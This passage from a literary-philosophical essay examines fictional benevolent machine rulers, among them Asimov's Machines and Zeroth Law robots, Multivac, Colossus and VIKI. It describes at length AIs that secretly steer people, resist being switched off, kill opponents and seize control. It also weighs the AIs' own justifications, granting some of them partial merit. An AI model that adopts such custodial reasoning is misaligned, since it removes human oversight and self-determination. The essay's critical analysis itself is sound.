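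Calvin also says that a Machine cannot harm anyone more than minimally, and then only to save a greater number. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* similarly says that the Machines break the First Law only for "very small values" of harm. The cave-in makes this hard to accept. In Calvin's theory, the Machine gave an engineer figures that caused part of a canal to collapse, so that he would lose his position. Nobody died, as far as the local administrator remembers, and the Machine may have known that nobody would. But if its forecast had been wrong, anyone working there could have been killed.

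The Machine's refusal to explain itself is weak evidence of good intentions, since a Machine with bad intentions would presumably have refused too. Calvin concludes that an explanation exists but would harm people if they heard it. Silver had already suggested that the First Law might stop a Machine from discussing data implying that it could hurt someone.

Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, instead calls the errors "artificial stupidity", deliberate mistakes that encourage people to believe that robots are fallible and that humans still have a role. Some officials do believe this. Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region, calls his Machine a labour-saving device that his people could do without. But Calvin's reading explains more, because mistakes meant only to make robots look fallible would not need to single out members of one society.

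### Byerley's dismay and Calvin's approval

Byerley sees that if Calvin is right, the Society for Humanity is right too, and mankind has lost its say in its future. He calls this horrible, but Calvin answers that it may be wonderful, because wars can at last be avoided and only the Machines are inevitable.

Calvin supplies much of the evidence for his side. Nobody can inspect the Machines or make them explain themselves, and she expects them to deal with any future opponent as they have dealt with the Society. She does not know where they are taking people, but suggests that the best future might be a pastoral civilization with fewer people, one enormous city, a rigid caste system, or anarchy. Whichever it is, the Machines would move towards it, preferably without telling anyone, since people would fight the change. Asimov Reviews describes the story as a "golden picture" of a world under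 the Three Laws, but that description fits poorly with a secret plan that might include a caste system.

The state of the world in 2052 supports Calvin's side. Ching Hso-lin, who administers the Eastern Region, had a great-grandfather who died in the Japanese invasion of China and a grandfather who lived through the civil war. Ching's region now feeds 1.7 billion people. The harms to weigh against this are a few damaged careers and some temporary layoffs. The Machines have also treated the Society more gently than Byerley meant to, since he wanted to ban it and drive its members from every responsible post.

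Calvin is biased toward robots. In "Evidence", the story before this one in the collection, she says that she likes robots considerably better than human beings, and that a robot would make the best possible ruler because the Laws would leave it incapable of tyranny. She privately believes that Byerley, the one official alarmed by hidden machine rule, is himself a robot who has passed for human all his life.

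Calvin's most interesting argument is that Byerley is mourning a control over the future that people never had. She tells him that mankind was always at the mercy of climate, war, and economic and social forces it did not understand. The Machines do understand these forces, so in her view people have lost nothing.

This argument has some merit. Ching's great-grandfather had no say in the invasion that killed him, and a man who lost his job in a slump in 1930 had very little say in the slump. But people can study a force they do not understand and gain some control over it. People in the Tropic Region have wiped out the tsetse fly and the malaria mosquito and turned deserts into gardens, perhaps with their Machine's help. Humans cannot study the Machines' plans in the same way, because the Machines conceal them.

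A slump also affects people whether or not they object to it. If Villafranca had merely misjudged the effect of heavy rain, he could have learned from it and built a better canal, but better engineering would not have saved him if the Machine had decided that he must lose his post.

Calvin's own theory also counts against her. In it, the Machines protect themselves because people might abandon or destroy them. So people have at least one large decision to make about their future, and the Machines secretly prevent them from making it.

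This is hidden steering, in which a custodian arranges events so that people's own choices lead where it wants. It is much less cruel than what happens in Two Rivers, and nobody operates on the Society's members. But Vrasayana has no idea that he has anything to resist, while Underhill, the android salesman whom the humanoids ruin, knows what he has lost and who took it. The Machine gets rid of Vrasayana by withholding the kind of warning that Mill's bystander had a duty to give the man on the unsafe bridge.

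The Machines' secrecy is paternalistic, since Calvin says that the truth might make people unhappy and hurt their pride, and that the Machines cannot allow that. The treatment of Vrasayana is not strictly paternalism, because the Machine acts for everyone else's benefit, not his.

### The Zeroth Law in *Robots and Empire*

Asimov took 35 years to turn Calvin's guess into a formal rule. An early version appears as a joke in his novel *The Caves of Steel*. As Clarke quotes it, the detective Elijah Baley suggests that a robot must not hurt a human being unless it can prove that this is for the person's "ultimate good after all". In the 1956 French translation, Jacques Brécard changed the person's good to the good of humanity in general, producing something like the Zeroth Law decades before Asimov named it.

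In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the robots Daneel Olivaw and Giskard Reventlov work out the Zeroth Law in conversation. Daneel looks human, while Giskard looks like a machine but can read and adjust minds. According to Fandomania's *The Fourth Robot Novel*, Daneel traces the idea to Baley's dying words. In a passage Clarke quotes, an individual life is "one thread in the tapestry" and matters little beside the whole.

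The robots also notice that the First Law is less fixed than they had supposed, because people can change its effect by redefining "human being" for a robot. One of them begins to say that robots might therefore modify the Laws themselves, but its brain seizes up before it can finish. Eventually they state the new law, which forbids a robot to injure humanity or, by doing nothing, to let it be harmed. This law overrides the First Law when the two conflict. VIKI, the computer in the film *I, Robot*, later uses the same extension to justify open force.

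Giskard has to apply the law almost at once. Two men from the planet Aurora, Amadiro and Mandamus, plan to destroy the Earth by making its crust radioactive. According to a plot summary from the reference publisher EBSCO, the robots go to Three Mile Island to stop them. According to Fandom's *R. Giskard Reventlov*, Giskard prevents Amadiro from carrying out his plan but lets Mandamus begin a slower one. He decides that a slow death for the Earth would be best for humanity because it would force people out into the galaxy.

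The decision destroys Giskard's brain. The harm to the people of Earth is definite, and he could have prevented it, while the benefit to humanity is a forecast covering thousands of years that he cannot be sure is correct. He reached the Zeroth Law by reasoning, but the First Law is built into his brain, and his doubtful argument is not strong enough to cancel it. Before he stops working, he passes his mental powers to Daneel.

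Calvin's Machines never face this difficulty because, she believes, they do only minor harm. In Giskard's case, the First Law acts as a crude check on a robot that does serious harm for a speculative benefit. The check comes too late to save the Earth, since Mandamus's machine is already running. It also does not last, because Daneel adapts himself over thousands of years until he can follow the Zeroth Law and survive.

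### Measuring harm to humanity

Robots in Asimov's other stories usually compare harms by counting the people affected. The justification in one story, which Clarke quotes, is that judging people's talent or usefulness would take a robot too long, "so we go by numbers". Counting does not settle what to do about the Earth. Clarke distinguishes two meanings of "humanity", and the Zeroth Law does not specify which applies. If it means all the individual people, poisoning the planet where billions of them live is an enormous harm, and Giskard has to show that other people will gain more. If it means something beyond those people, such as the species and its future, the loss of the Earth might count as a benefit even if everyone now living there would be worse off.

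A human roboticist in the novel objects that humanity is an abstraction. She argues that one can see an injury to a person, but nobody can point to humanity or see an injury to it. The robot later answers that it can detect the hum of mental activity from everyone on Earth and imagine a similar hum from the whole galaxy, so one can point to humanity after all. Clarke suspects that robots which learn to handle such abstractions will become good at sophistry. He has a point, because detecting that humanity exists is very different from measuring whether something has harmed it. A population of drugged or frightened people would presumably also produce a hum.

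Clarke also observes that the robots adopt the law because they judge themselves more capable than anyone else of dealing with its problems. He expects robots under the revised laws to be more paternalistic than those under the original three laws. The original First Law could lead a robot to drag an individual away from a risk he had chosen. The Zeroth Law gives it a reason to manage whole societies and to let particular people come to harm in the process.

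Looper's *Foundation Season 3* quotes a robot in the television series *Foundation* who describes the law as putting humanity "over the fate of any one human". This description understates Giskard's sacrifice, since he gave up a planet.

### Daneel's hidden guidance

Giskard's choice also rests on a judgment about what robots do to people. The Spacers, whose ancestors settled fifty worlds, live for centuries surrounded by robot servants, and their societies have stopped expanding. A newer wave of settlers from Earth is doing better without robots. In Fandom's account, observing Baley persuades Giskard to support emigration. He then uses his powers to promote it, and alters some of Earth's robots so that they will influence officials in its favour. His conclusion resembles that of Campbell's Machine, which decided that its care was making people worse.

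Unlike Campbell's Machine, which leaves, Asimov's robots withdraw from daily life but keep guiding humanity in secret. In "Evidence", Calvin predicts that a robot ruler would step down after a decent term and never reveal what he was, because it would hurt people to learn that a robot had governed them. Daneel keeps the secret but does not step down. In *Prelude to Foundation* (1988), set thousands of years after Giskard's death, he lives as a man named Demerzel, the chief adviser to a galactic emperor. He manoeuvres the mathematician Hari Seldon into developing psychohistory, a science that predicts how very large populations will behave. The Zeroth Law had always needed something like psychohistory, because a robot cannot apply the law without forecasting how its actions will affect humanity.

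Hiding lets Daneel address one of the two complaints people might make about a custodian. The settlers farm, trade and fight without robots, so they do not go soft as the Spacers did. But they still have no say in where Daneel is taking them, and they cannot object because they do not know he exists.

In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set later in the fictional history, Daneel lives inside the Moon. He tells his visitors that in practice the robots could never decide what injures humanity, because humanity, unlike a person, is an abstraction. He has tried to solve this by founding Gaia, a planet whose inhabitants share one mind. If all of humanity joined such a mind, it would become a single concrete object, and a robot could tell whether it was being hurt. Daneel's plan would alter the minds of the whole species, partly to make a robot's rule easier to follow.

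### "The Life and Times of Multivac"

In *The Life and Times of Multivac*, Asimov (1975) had already imagined people escaping from a kindly machine. He set the story several centuries ahead, after a catastrophe, because he thought that emotion and side issues obscured the quarrel between man and machine in the present. Computers have saved the survivors and merged into one worldwide system, Multivac. Five million people live long, comfortable lives, and fifty million robots tend the land. People choose their own work unless Multivac judges it harmful to human happiness, and they need permission to have children. Asimov explains that they may say whatever they like because talk is unimportant, and that Multivac prevents or punishes only acts.

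Simon Hines tries to smash one of Multivac's outlets. Ronald Bakst, who designs mathematical games, gives evidence against him, and Multivac takes away Hines's work permits for two years. Bakst's partner, Noreen, leaves him in disgust. When he reminds her that people now live long, secure and happy lives, she replies, "We live worthlessly now." She thinks that people could run the robots, farms and mines themselves, well enough at first and better with practice. When Bakst answers that people already have whatever work they choose, she says this is true only if the work is unimportant.

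Noreen speaks for a self-appointed Congress of fourteen people who want freedom but have no means of getting it. They can punish someone only by refusing to speak to them, because Multivac protects people from physical harm but does not force anyone to keep them company. They decide to put Bakst on trial when they learn that he has asked Multivac to search for a combination of genes that would produce people more content to leave decisions to it. Multivac called the idea good and agreed to spend time on it.

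In the complete text, which Creative Computing (1978) reprinted, Bakst defends himself by saying the request was a trap. Multivac's ethics let nothing stand in the way of human happiness, and it believes people would be happiest if they accepted its direction. So it has put all its spare capacity into a problem that Bakst thinks is endless, and for two months it has been running the world carelessly, with calls failing to connect. Bakst has also proved that any network like Multivac has at least one point where a single failure will spread until everything breaks down. That point is in Denver, where he is standing, and Multivac is too distracted, and trusts him too much, to stop him. He pulls a joint apart, and the machine's soft noise dies away.

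Bakst wins by exploiting the absolute priority that Multivac gives to human happiness. A ruler that also cared about keeping the telephones working would have rationed its time. The trap was dangerous because, as Noreen points out, Multivac might have solved the problem. It would then have ruled permanently over people bred to like its rule, much as the humanoids use surgery to make Sledge accept theirs.

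Bakst also treats people much as Asimov's hidden robots do. He decides alone what is best for five million people, conceals his plan even from those who agree with him, and leaves no way to reverse it. Noreen and the Congress had at least asked for freedom, but nobody had asked everyone else whether they wanted it.

The fourteen members, present as images, stare at him in silence. Asimov describes them as stupefied, and only moments have passed, so their silence may just be shock. They also have reason to be afraid, because Noreen herself has said they will need practice at running the world, and they must now start. Bakst tells them sharply that they have talked of freedom and now they have it. Then, less certain, he asks, "Isn't that what you want?" and the story ends before anyone answers.

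## Colossus, the computer that ends war by threat

Unlike Asimov's Machines, which steer people secretly, Colossus, the computer in D. F. Jones's novel of the same name (1966), announces to the world that it is in charge and explains what will happen to anyone who interferes. Its only task is to prevent war, and its only means of enforcing its will is the nuclear missiles it controls. Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) keeps most of the plot but changes some of the killings and the last line.

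### The handover

In the novel's opening, Charles Forbin, who has led the project for twelve years, tells the President of the United States of North America that Colossus is ready to take over the country's nuclear arsenal. The government expects this to make the world safer, because a computer has no emotions and a president might panic or lose his temper. In the film, the President assures the public that Colossus cannot act unless there is a threat, which leaves the machine to judge what counts as a threat.

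The President also wants to be rid of the job. In the opening chapter, which BingeBooks reprints, he remembers the "buck stops here" sign on Harry Truman's desk and says that Colossus will take "the big buck of a mega-million lives". Forbin is uneasy and compares the project to an insecticide that killed the predators of the red mite and let the mites multiply, until the army had to clear thousands of acres with flame-throwers. He says people could at least withdraw the insecticide, "but this time there is no way of walking back." The President replies that he can handle side effects as they crop up, and schedules the activation for two days later.

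Forbin also mentions that Colossus carried out the final check on whether it could be trusted. His team could find no more faults, and research showed that Colossus would search better than they could, so it inspected itself for three days and nights. It said it was satisfied about an hour before the meeting.

Soon after activation, Colossus reports that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. In the novel, Forbin agrees because the request seems to fit the machine's mission of defence. In the film, the President agrees because he hopes to learn what Guardian can do. The computers start with simple arithmetic and are soon exchanging mathematics that nobody can follow. Both governments fear for their military secrets, so they cut the link.

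The computers demand that the leaders restore the link between them. When the leaders refuse, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas, and the leaders hurriedly give in. In the novel, the computers then destroy both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people. In the film, Colossus intercepts the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys a Siberian oil field and a nearby town. To cover this up, the Americans announce that a test missile went off course and destroyed itself, and the Soviets blame a meteorite.

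### Why nobody can take back control

Kirkus Reviews quoted the novel's boast that "no human being can touch Colossus". The computer sits inside the Rocky Mountains, and in the film it also has its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat. The defences make sense because a deterrent that a Soviet agent could disable would not deter much, but they keep out Forbin just as effectively.

Colossus has no override for a similar reason. If an official could cancel a launch, an enemy might bribe him, threaten his family or bet that he would lose his nerve. Forbin tells the President that the "whole point is the Project's unstoppability". Any off switch his team gave the President would also have given the enemy a target. Sledge faced much the same problem when he designed the humanoids.

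Colossus needs a great deal of information to recognise an attack, and it puts the same ability to work against its makers. It listens to the hotline between Moscow and Washington and has cameras and microphones trained on Forbin. In the film, he slips away to Europe to meet Guardian's designer, Kuprin. The computers find out, order Forbin home and tell Soviet agents to kill Kuprin at once or lose Moscow. The agents obey. (In the novel his name is Kupri, and the agents also behead him.)

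Colossus has no robots, so it depends on people to do its killing, and people, unlike humanoids, can take pity on a victim. The threat to Moscow makes such mercy much less likely. An agent who spared Kuprin would be risking millions of lives, very likely including his own family's, so even a kind man might shoot.

The link also removes the one power that could have held Colossus in check. While Guardian was a rival, each computer's missiles could deter the other. Once they merge, they can threaten both countries with both arsenals.

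Forbin still finds a way to plot, by telling Colossus that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress and that they need to be alone in bed. In the film, Colossus asks how many nights a week he requires a woman. When he says every night, Colossus replies that it asked what he required, not what he wanted, and they settle on four. The scene is comic, but Colossus now controls a part of Forbin's private life that has no bearing on nuclear war.

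The conspirators correctly see that Colossus would have no power without missiles, so they plan to disable the warheads secretly during maintenance. In the film this would take three years, but the work speeds up when Colossus orders the two governments to re-aim their missiles at countries it does not yet control, which gives technicians a reason to visit the missiles. Meanwhile some programmers try to overload the computer with a doctored test program. Colossus has them shot outside their workplace, has the bodies left there for 24 hours and names their replacements.

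Colossus has also known about the sabotage of the warheads, and lets it continue until the saboteurs can be punished in front of the whole world. The humanoids similarly let Sledge finish his weapon, but they did so because they wanted his invention.

The leaders have good reason to keep giving way. Each time, they must choose between a single concession, such as a link, a camera or a scientist's death, and the loss of a city, which would be worse. But every concession leaves them less able to resist the next demand. Their best chance to resist was in the President's office, before anyone had switched Colossus on.

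### The case Colossus makes

Near the end of the film, Colossus tells the world that it is "the voice of world control". In the transcript in TCM's *The Forbin Project*, it says it will bring "the peace of plenty and content" if people obey and "the peace of unburied death" if they disobey.

Colossus first argues that it has done what it was built to do. "The object in constructing me was to prevent war," it says in lines quoted in RetroZap's *Colossus*, and "This object is attained." This is true in that neither superpower can now attack the other, but the President had given Colossus a narrower job. In the announcement that Kirkus Reviews quotes, he hands it the defence of the nation and, with it, of the free world. Colossus has widened that job to preventing all war, much as Asimov's robots widened a duty to protect each person into a duty to protect humanity.

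Critics disagree about whether Colossus has rebelled. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes a machine that "develops ambitions of its own" and ignores all commands. Strange Horizons argues that its ambition follows from its purpose, because people are the greatest source of war and a machine that must guarantee peace therefore has to control them. This explains the missiles and the surveillance well. It explains less well why Colossus orders Forbin to build an enormous new computer, partly so that it can pursue knowledge. Colossus might need a more powerful computer to keep the peace, but it has already achieved peace by then.

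In its second argument, Colossus admits to killing thousands of people but says it had to establish control to save millions later. It also promises to solve famine, overpopulation and disease.

Colossus then anticipates the complaint that people have lost their freedom. It replies that "freedom is an illusion", that they have lost only their pride, and that being ruled by a machine is not as bad for them as being ruled by other people. The comparison with human rulers is the stronger part of this argument. Very few people in 1970 had any say in whether the missiles were launched, and a farmer in Ukraine could no more overrule the General Secretary than he can overrule Colossus. Still, American voters could replace a president who frightened them. People also lose more than their pride under Colossus. The film's new computer will cover Crete (the Isle of Wight in the novel), and Crete's 500,000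 inhabitants have to leave their homes.

Colossus predicts that people will defend it out of self-interest, and it tells Forbin that in time they will regard it "not only with respect and awe, but with love". *Evil AI @ The Movies* calls it optimistic to expect love from a "slave population", but says the appeal to self-interest has some logic. Colossus expects to win people over with peace and enough food, without operating on their brains as the humanoids do. But it also kills its opponents, so people will have good reason to profess love whether or not they feel it.

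The film ends with Forbin answering "Never!" In the novel he makes the same vow, but the last word is "Never?"

### Whether Colossus is benevolent

A custodian only has to believe that it is acting for people's good, so Colossus qualifies if it is sincere. There is some evidence that it is, since a machine that cared only about preventing war would have no need to cure diseases.

The case for Colossus's rule is strongest if nuclear war is otherwise fairly likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 1 per cent chance of a war that would kill 500 million people, or an average of five million deaths a year. The film's Colossus kills some thousands of people once and reduces the risk of such a war to almost nothing. On those figures, refusing its rule would mean accepting far more deaths for the sake of self-government.

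Mill's objection to paternalism does not help much against Colossus either, since he allowed force to prevent harm to others and a nuclear war harms almost everyone. Taking missiles away from the two governments is easier to justify than taking novels away from Aurora, the housewife in Williamson's story. The governments already kept the peace by threatening each other's civilians, so anyone who accepts nuclear deterrence will have trouble condemning Colossus simply for making threats.

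But the arithmetic should also compare Colossus with gentler ways of preventing war. Once the two computers had merged, they could have kept the superpowers from attacking each other by refusing to launch. Colossus arguably still needed a deterrent, because other countries had weapons and people might have recovered the old missiles or built new ones, but that does not justify most of the killing.

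In the film, Colossus interrupts its broadcast to explode two of the sabotaged missiles in their silos, one in each country, so that people will "learn by experience" not to interfere. In the novel, it detonates a warhead at an American silo and then sends a Soviet missile to Los Angeles. Forbin, in anguish, asks it to kill him. Colossus had already discovered the sabotage and could have exposed the plot and ordered repairs. It also didn't need to prove that it would fire, because it had already done so when the governments cut the link. The people of Los Angeles had no part in the sabotage, and Mill permits restraining an aggressor but not killing his neighbours.

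The illustrative figures also leave out a new danger. Colossus keeps its missiles armed and promises to use them on the disobedient, so the risk of nuclear war now depends partly on whether somebody disobeys. The same threat can enforce any other order, and Colossus uses it to empty an island and put Forbin under guard as well as to keep the peace. Colossus may sincerely want people to be well fed and safe, but much of what it does protects its own rule, and it treats the two goals as the same.

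### The robot police of *The Day the Earth Stood Still*

Robert Wise's film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951) presents a very similar bargain as good advice. Klaatu, a courteous, human-looking alien, lands in Washington with a huge robot named Gort. In his closing speech, he explains that the other planets have created a race of robot policemen and given them absolute, irrevocable power in matters of aggression. The robots act automatically against the aggressor at the first sign of violence, so the planets live without armies. Earth may govern itself as it likes, but if it carries its violence into space, the other planets will have it burned to a cinder. Klaatu tells his listeners that their choice is simple, as Colossus does when describing its own offer.

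Klaatu's terms are better than Colossus's in some respects. His robots punish only aggression, whereas Colossus plans to direct science, population and Forbin's private life. The planets also chose to put themselves under the robots, though their descendants had no say. Klaatu demonstrates his power more gently, stopping electricity almost everywhere on Earth for half an hour but sparing hospitals and aircraft in flight. The bombs that Colossus sets off seem even less necessary by comparison.

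In other respects Klaatu's offer is worse. Earth has had no part in making the rules, and the penalty would fall on the whole planet, including everyone who had opposed the violence. Colossus never carries out anything on that scale. Klaatu also doesn't explain what happens if a robot mistakes an accident for an attack. Gort kills two soldiers guarding him, and he stops only because Helen Benson repeats the words Klaatu taught her to stop him. There are no such words for Colossus, and Klaatu's speech does not suggest that the people of Earth will be given any.

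The Day the Earth Stood Still makes its bargain easy to like by having Klaatu present it, a gentle man whom nervous soldiers have shot twice. Colossus has to argue for its own rule in a synthetic voice while it is blowing people up. Viewers who admire Klaatu's system and detest Colossus may be right, because Klaatu's robots police only aggression, but part of the difference comes from who presents each system.

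### What happens when Colossus falls

Jones gave an uncomfortable answer to Forbin's "Never?" in the sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), set five years later. Forbin is now married to Cleo, has a son and works for Colossus as its Director of Staff. He despises the Sect, a growing movement that worships the computer as a god, but he accepts Colossus's rule. War, poverty and most sports are gone, and audiences instead watch replica First World War battleships fight each other. The penalty for anti-machine activity is still beheading.

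Cleo belongs to the Fellowship, a secret group that wants to destroy Colossus. She receives a radio message from Mars offering help, but the Sect then arrests her. Colossus sends her for three months to an "Emotional Study Center" on Tahiti, where it is trying to understand human feeling by re-enacting the Rape of the Sabine Women, the Roman legend in which men abduct women to be their wives. Five years of peace and plenty had reconciled Forbin, her husband, to Colossus, but he changes sides when he learns how it is treating her. He collects a mathematical problem from the Martians, and his colleague Blake feeds it to Colossus, which breaks down.

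As it fails, Colossus tries to warn Forbin about a threat from space that it was preparing to meet. Within hours, Blake, now free, uses the battleships to threaten the world's capitals and make himself ruler, which supports Colossus's claim that people would be worse off under one another. The approaching Martians then send Forbin a message telling him not to restart Colossus.

In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians reveal that they want half of Earth's oxygen to shield themselves from the Crab Nebula's radiation. Taking it will kill nearly a quarter of humanity. The people who overthrew Colossus for the sake of freedom did so at the invaders' invitation, and lost their best defence. This gives Colossus a better excuse than it had in the first novel, but only for preparing a defence. It could have watched the sky without Tahiti, and if it had told people about the danger earlier,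 some of them might have hesitated to trust the Martians.

Jones has Blake break into the mountain in Colorado and restart the original computer, hoping that it will save everyone. It studies the facts and concludes that the Martians should go ahead because their plan is in humanity's long-term interest, even though it will kill a quarter of the people now alive. Asimov's robot Giskard reasoned similarly when he let the Earth become radioactive, but doubt destroyed him, whereas Colossus shows no such distress.

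Later Colossus tells Blake that a compromise may be possible. Forbin, out of contact, has taken command of the battleships and is steaming towards the Collector, the Martians' oxygen machine. He destroys it but dies in the attack. Colossus buries him and agrees with the Martians on a smaller Collector that will take the oxygen slowly. Colossus had begun looking for a settlement before Forbin fired, so his attack may have been unnecessary, though it may also have led the Martians to accept less. Under the agreement, Colossus will guide people to Mars when the Sun swells and destroys the Earth.

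## VIKI in the film I, Robot

Like Colossus, VIKI, the computer in Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004), believes that people will destroy themselves unless a machine takes charge. Colossus rules by threatening cities with missiles, but VIKI has millions of household robots, so she can send a single family indoors.

VIKI is probably the best-known machine custodian, because far more people have seen the film than have read Williamson or Jones. Bullard and Weiss, in *I, Robot Didn’t Actually Start Off as an Isaac Asimov Adaptation*, put its worldwide takings at more than $353 million. About $145 million came from the United States and Canada, or over 20 million tickets at 2004 prices. The film may also have aged well. A film writer for Cinemore asked students in a university lecture to discuss a favourite video work, and many chose *I, Robot*.

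### The takeover

VIKI (Virtual Interactive Kinetic Intelligence) speaks with a woman's voice and runs the Chicago headquarters of U.S. Robotics. In 2035 the company is releasing the NS-5, a robot that cooks, babysits and balances the chequebook. The studio's *I, Robot Retail Pressbook* (2004) says the launch will roughly triple the number of robots in the country, to one for every five people.

Every ordinary NS-5 has a permanent link to the company's network, and VIKI uses it to override the Three Laws. Under her control, the NS-5s destroy the older models, which still follow the Laws and might have defended people. They then fill the streets of major American cities, impose a curfew and overwhelm the Chicago police. They also strangle Lawrence Robertson, the head of the company.

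Alfred Lanning, the scientist who built VIKI, foresaw this, but she watched him too closely for him to warn anyone. So he built Sonny, an NS-5 with no link to the network and the ability to disobey the Laws, and had Sonny kill him. He expected his strange death to bring in Del Spooner, a detective who already distrusted robots.

k-punk's *On I, Robot and Machine Intelligence* (2004) describes the film's twist as robots doing evil without breaking their programming. That is true of VIKI, who insists that the Three Laws are all that guide her. It is not true of the NS-5s, which go back to normal as soon as Spooner destroys her. Williamson's humanoids share one mind from the start, whereas each NS-5 would be safe enough if nobody could rewrite it from a distance. A short review on a University of York website takes this as the moral of the film, and warns against letting a robot stay in constant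 contact with a manufacturer that can patch its behaviour.

### VIKI's argument

VIKI explains herself to Spooner, Sonny and the robot psychologist Susan Calvin in a speech that *The Zeroth Law of Robotics and the Robot Unconscious* quotes at length. Set out in steps, with one that she leaves unsaid, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Three Laws make robots responsible for keeping people safe.
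2. This duty is owed to humanity as a whole, so robots may sacrifice some people to protect the rest.
3. People wage wars, poison the Earth and keep inventing new ways to destroy themselves, and left alone they will eventually succeed.
4. They cannot be trusted to stop.
5. Robots can stop them by taking control, at the cost of some lives and some freedom.
6. No gentler method would work. (This is the unspoken step.)
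7. Robots must therefore take control.

The essay calls VIKI's thinking "spurious", but says that her basic idea, that robots could help a species in trouble, is not necessarily wrong. It does not identify the step where her reasoning fails.

The second step is the most obviously doubtful. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, and VIKI turns this into permission to injure some people for the sake of others. This plainly misreads the law, but the law does need some rule for weighing one person's harm against another's. Salon's *Mean machines*, an article about the film, gives the example of a robot guarding a terrorist who has planted a time bomb. If the robot tortures him, it injures a human being, and if it does not, it allows other people to come to harm. The ranking of the Three Laws doesn't resolve the conflict, because both harms fall under the First. VIKI chooses whatever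 loses fewer lives. Many people would accept that choice in some emergencies, such as shooting a man who is about to blow up a train. They could do so without accepting that it is right to shoot passengers, and most of the people VIKI attacks are more like the passengers than the bomber.

The third step is a forecast, and VIKI offers very little evidence for it. Countries do wage wars and pollute, but they have done so for a long time without humanity dying out. The Chicago of 2035 looks prosperous, and SF Encyclopedia notes that the film presents it as more of a utopia than a dystopia. But VIKI does not need certainty, because even a small chance of extinction would matter a great deal, as a small yearly risk of nuclear war did in the case for Colossus. A sceptic who thinks her forecast is wildly exaggerated might still agree that some action is needed.

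The sixth step fails. VIKI never tries anything milder, such as publishing her forecast or having her robots refuse to work in weapons factories. If the risk of extinction was low, she also had time to try such things first. Her curfew is also poorly suited to the dangers she lists. Governments fight wars, and confining households in American cities does nothing to disarm an army. Much of the killing happens because people resist the curfew, so she causes a good part of the violence she then has to put down.

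VIKI could reply that people would have switched her off if she had warned them. She may be right, since Spooner destroys her as soon as he can. But that is a reason for secrecy rather than force, and Asimov's Machines kept the peace in secret without sending robots into the streets.

Another problem with the fifth step is that VIKI gives no date or test for ending her rule, even though she tells her listeners they are "so like children" and parents expect their children to grow up.

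### The girl in the river

Spooner distrusts robots because one saved him instead of a twelve-year-old girl. A truck driver fell asleep and knocked two cars into a river, one carrying Spooner and the other carrying the girl, Sarah. A passing NS-4, the model before the NS-5, jumped in, and Spooner shouted at it to save Sarah. According to a plot summary on IMDb, the robot calculated that he had a 45 per cent chance of survival and she had only 11 per cent. It pulled him out, and Sarah drowned.

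TIME's *ROBOT* (2007) calls Spooner a "troubled and bigoted cop", and he does treat robots badly, but his complaint about the rescue deserves an answer. He says that Sarah's 11 per cent chance of survival was enough, because she was somebody's baby, and that a human being would have known it.

If the percentages are each person's chance of survival when the robot goes to them first, a hundred accidents like this one would leave about 45 survivors under the robot's rule and 11 under Spooner's. The robot's rule also does better if we count years of life instead of lives. If Sarah had 70 years ahead of her and Spooner had 45, rescuing her would save 7.7 years on average, and rescuing him would save about 20.

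Spooner therefore needs a reason that does not depend on the odds. He might say that children should be rescued before adults. He might also say that the choice was partly his, since he was offering to give up only his own chance. The Three Laws left room for the robot to follow that choice. Whichever person it rescued, the other would drown, so the First Law gave it grounds to rescue either one. The Second Law requires robots to obey people, and Spooner had given a clear order. The robot could have used that order to decide between them, but it decided by the odds first.

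VIKI makes the same calculation as the NS-4, but for the whole human species. Both estimate how many people each course of action will save, choose the one that saves the most, and ignore what the people themselves are asking for. One girl dies in the river as a result, while in Chicago an unknown number of people die and everyone else loses their freedom.

But the NS-4's choice differs from VIKI's. Sarah and Spooner were already drowning when the NS-4 arrived, and it killed neither of them. It also had to predict only the next few minutes. VIKI kills people who were in no danger until she acted, based on a forecast about the whole future of the species. A person can consistently think that the NS-4 chose correctly and that VIKI is a murderer. The film encourages viewers to condemn both for the same coldness, which is unfair to the NS-4.

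### Sonny's reply

At first Sonny seems to take VIKI's side. He says that the created must sometimes protect the creator, "even against his will", and holds a gun to Calvin's head. Then he winks at Spooner, who had earlier told him that people wink as a sign of trust. Later, as Sonny helps destroy VIKI, she asks whether he sees the logic of her plan. He says that he does, but it "just seems too heartless".

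Sonny grants VIKI's logic but rejects the conclusion. People often reason this way, and sensibly, though it can sound like a refusal to argue. If an apparently valid argument ends in something terrible, a listener may be surer that the conclusion is wrong than that every premise is right. He can then reject the argument before he has found the faulty premise. VIKI's argument wrongly assumes that nothing gentler would work, but a listener who stopped to look for that mistake might well find it too late.

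But feelings are also unreliable about large numbers. Spooner remembers Sarah's name and face, but nobody can picture the 34 extra people who would survive a hundred accidents under the robot's rule. If VIKI's forecast were correct and force were the only remedy, refusing her plan would also be heartless towards everyone who would die in the catastrophe. The sense that her plan is heartless is a good reason to recheck her argument and demand far more evidence, but it cannot show by itself that she is wrong.

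Sonny then faces a choice like the NS-4's. He is carrying the nanites, microscopic machines that can destroy VIKI's brain, when Calvin is about to fall to her death. Spooner shouts at him to save her, much as he shouted in the river. By VIKI's reasoning, Sonny should let Calvin fall because a whole country needs the nanites. He throws them towards Spooner and goes to Calvin. Spooner catches them, drops down the shaft and slows his fall by digging his robotic left hand into the machinery. Sonny's choice does no harm only because the throw and the catch both succeed. Had Spooner missed, the film would have had to address whether saving Calvin was still right.

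### VIKI and the Machines of 1950

VIKI extends the First Law from individual people to humanity, as the Machines do in "The Evitable Conflict". In the story, Susan Calvin approves of this. In the film, she also prefers robots to people, as Proyas says in the *Pressbook*, but she helps to destroy VIKI.

The verdicts differ largely because the two audiences see different things. Asimov's readers can weigh the Machines' secrecy against a peaceful, well-fed world. VIKI falls within hours of imposing her curfew, so viewers watch robots beat down policemen but never see any benefit of her rule. She does treat people more openly than the Machines do, since she explains her plan to Spooner and Calvin, and people who can see robots in the street know they have something to fight.

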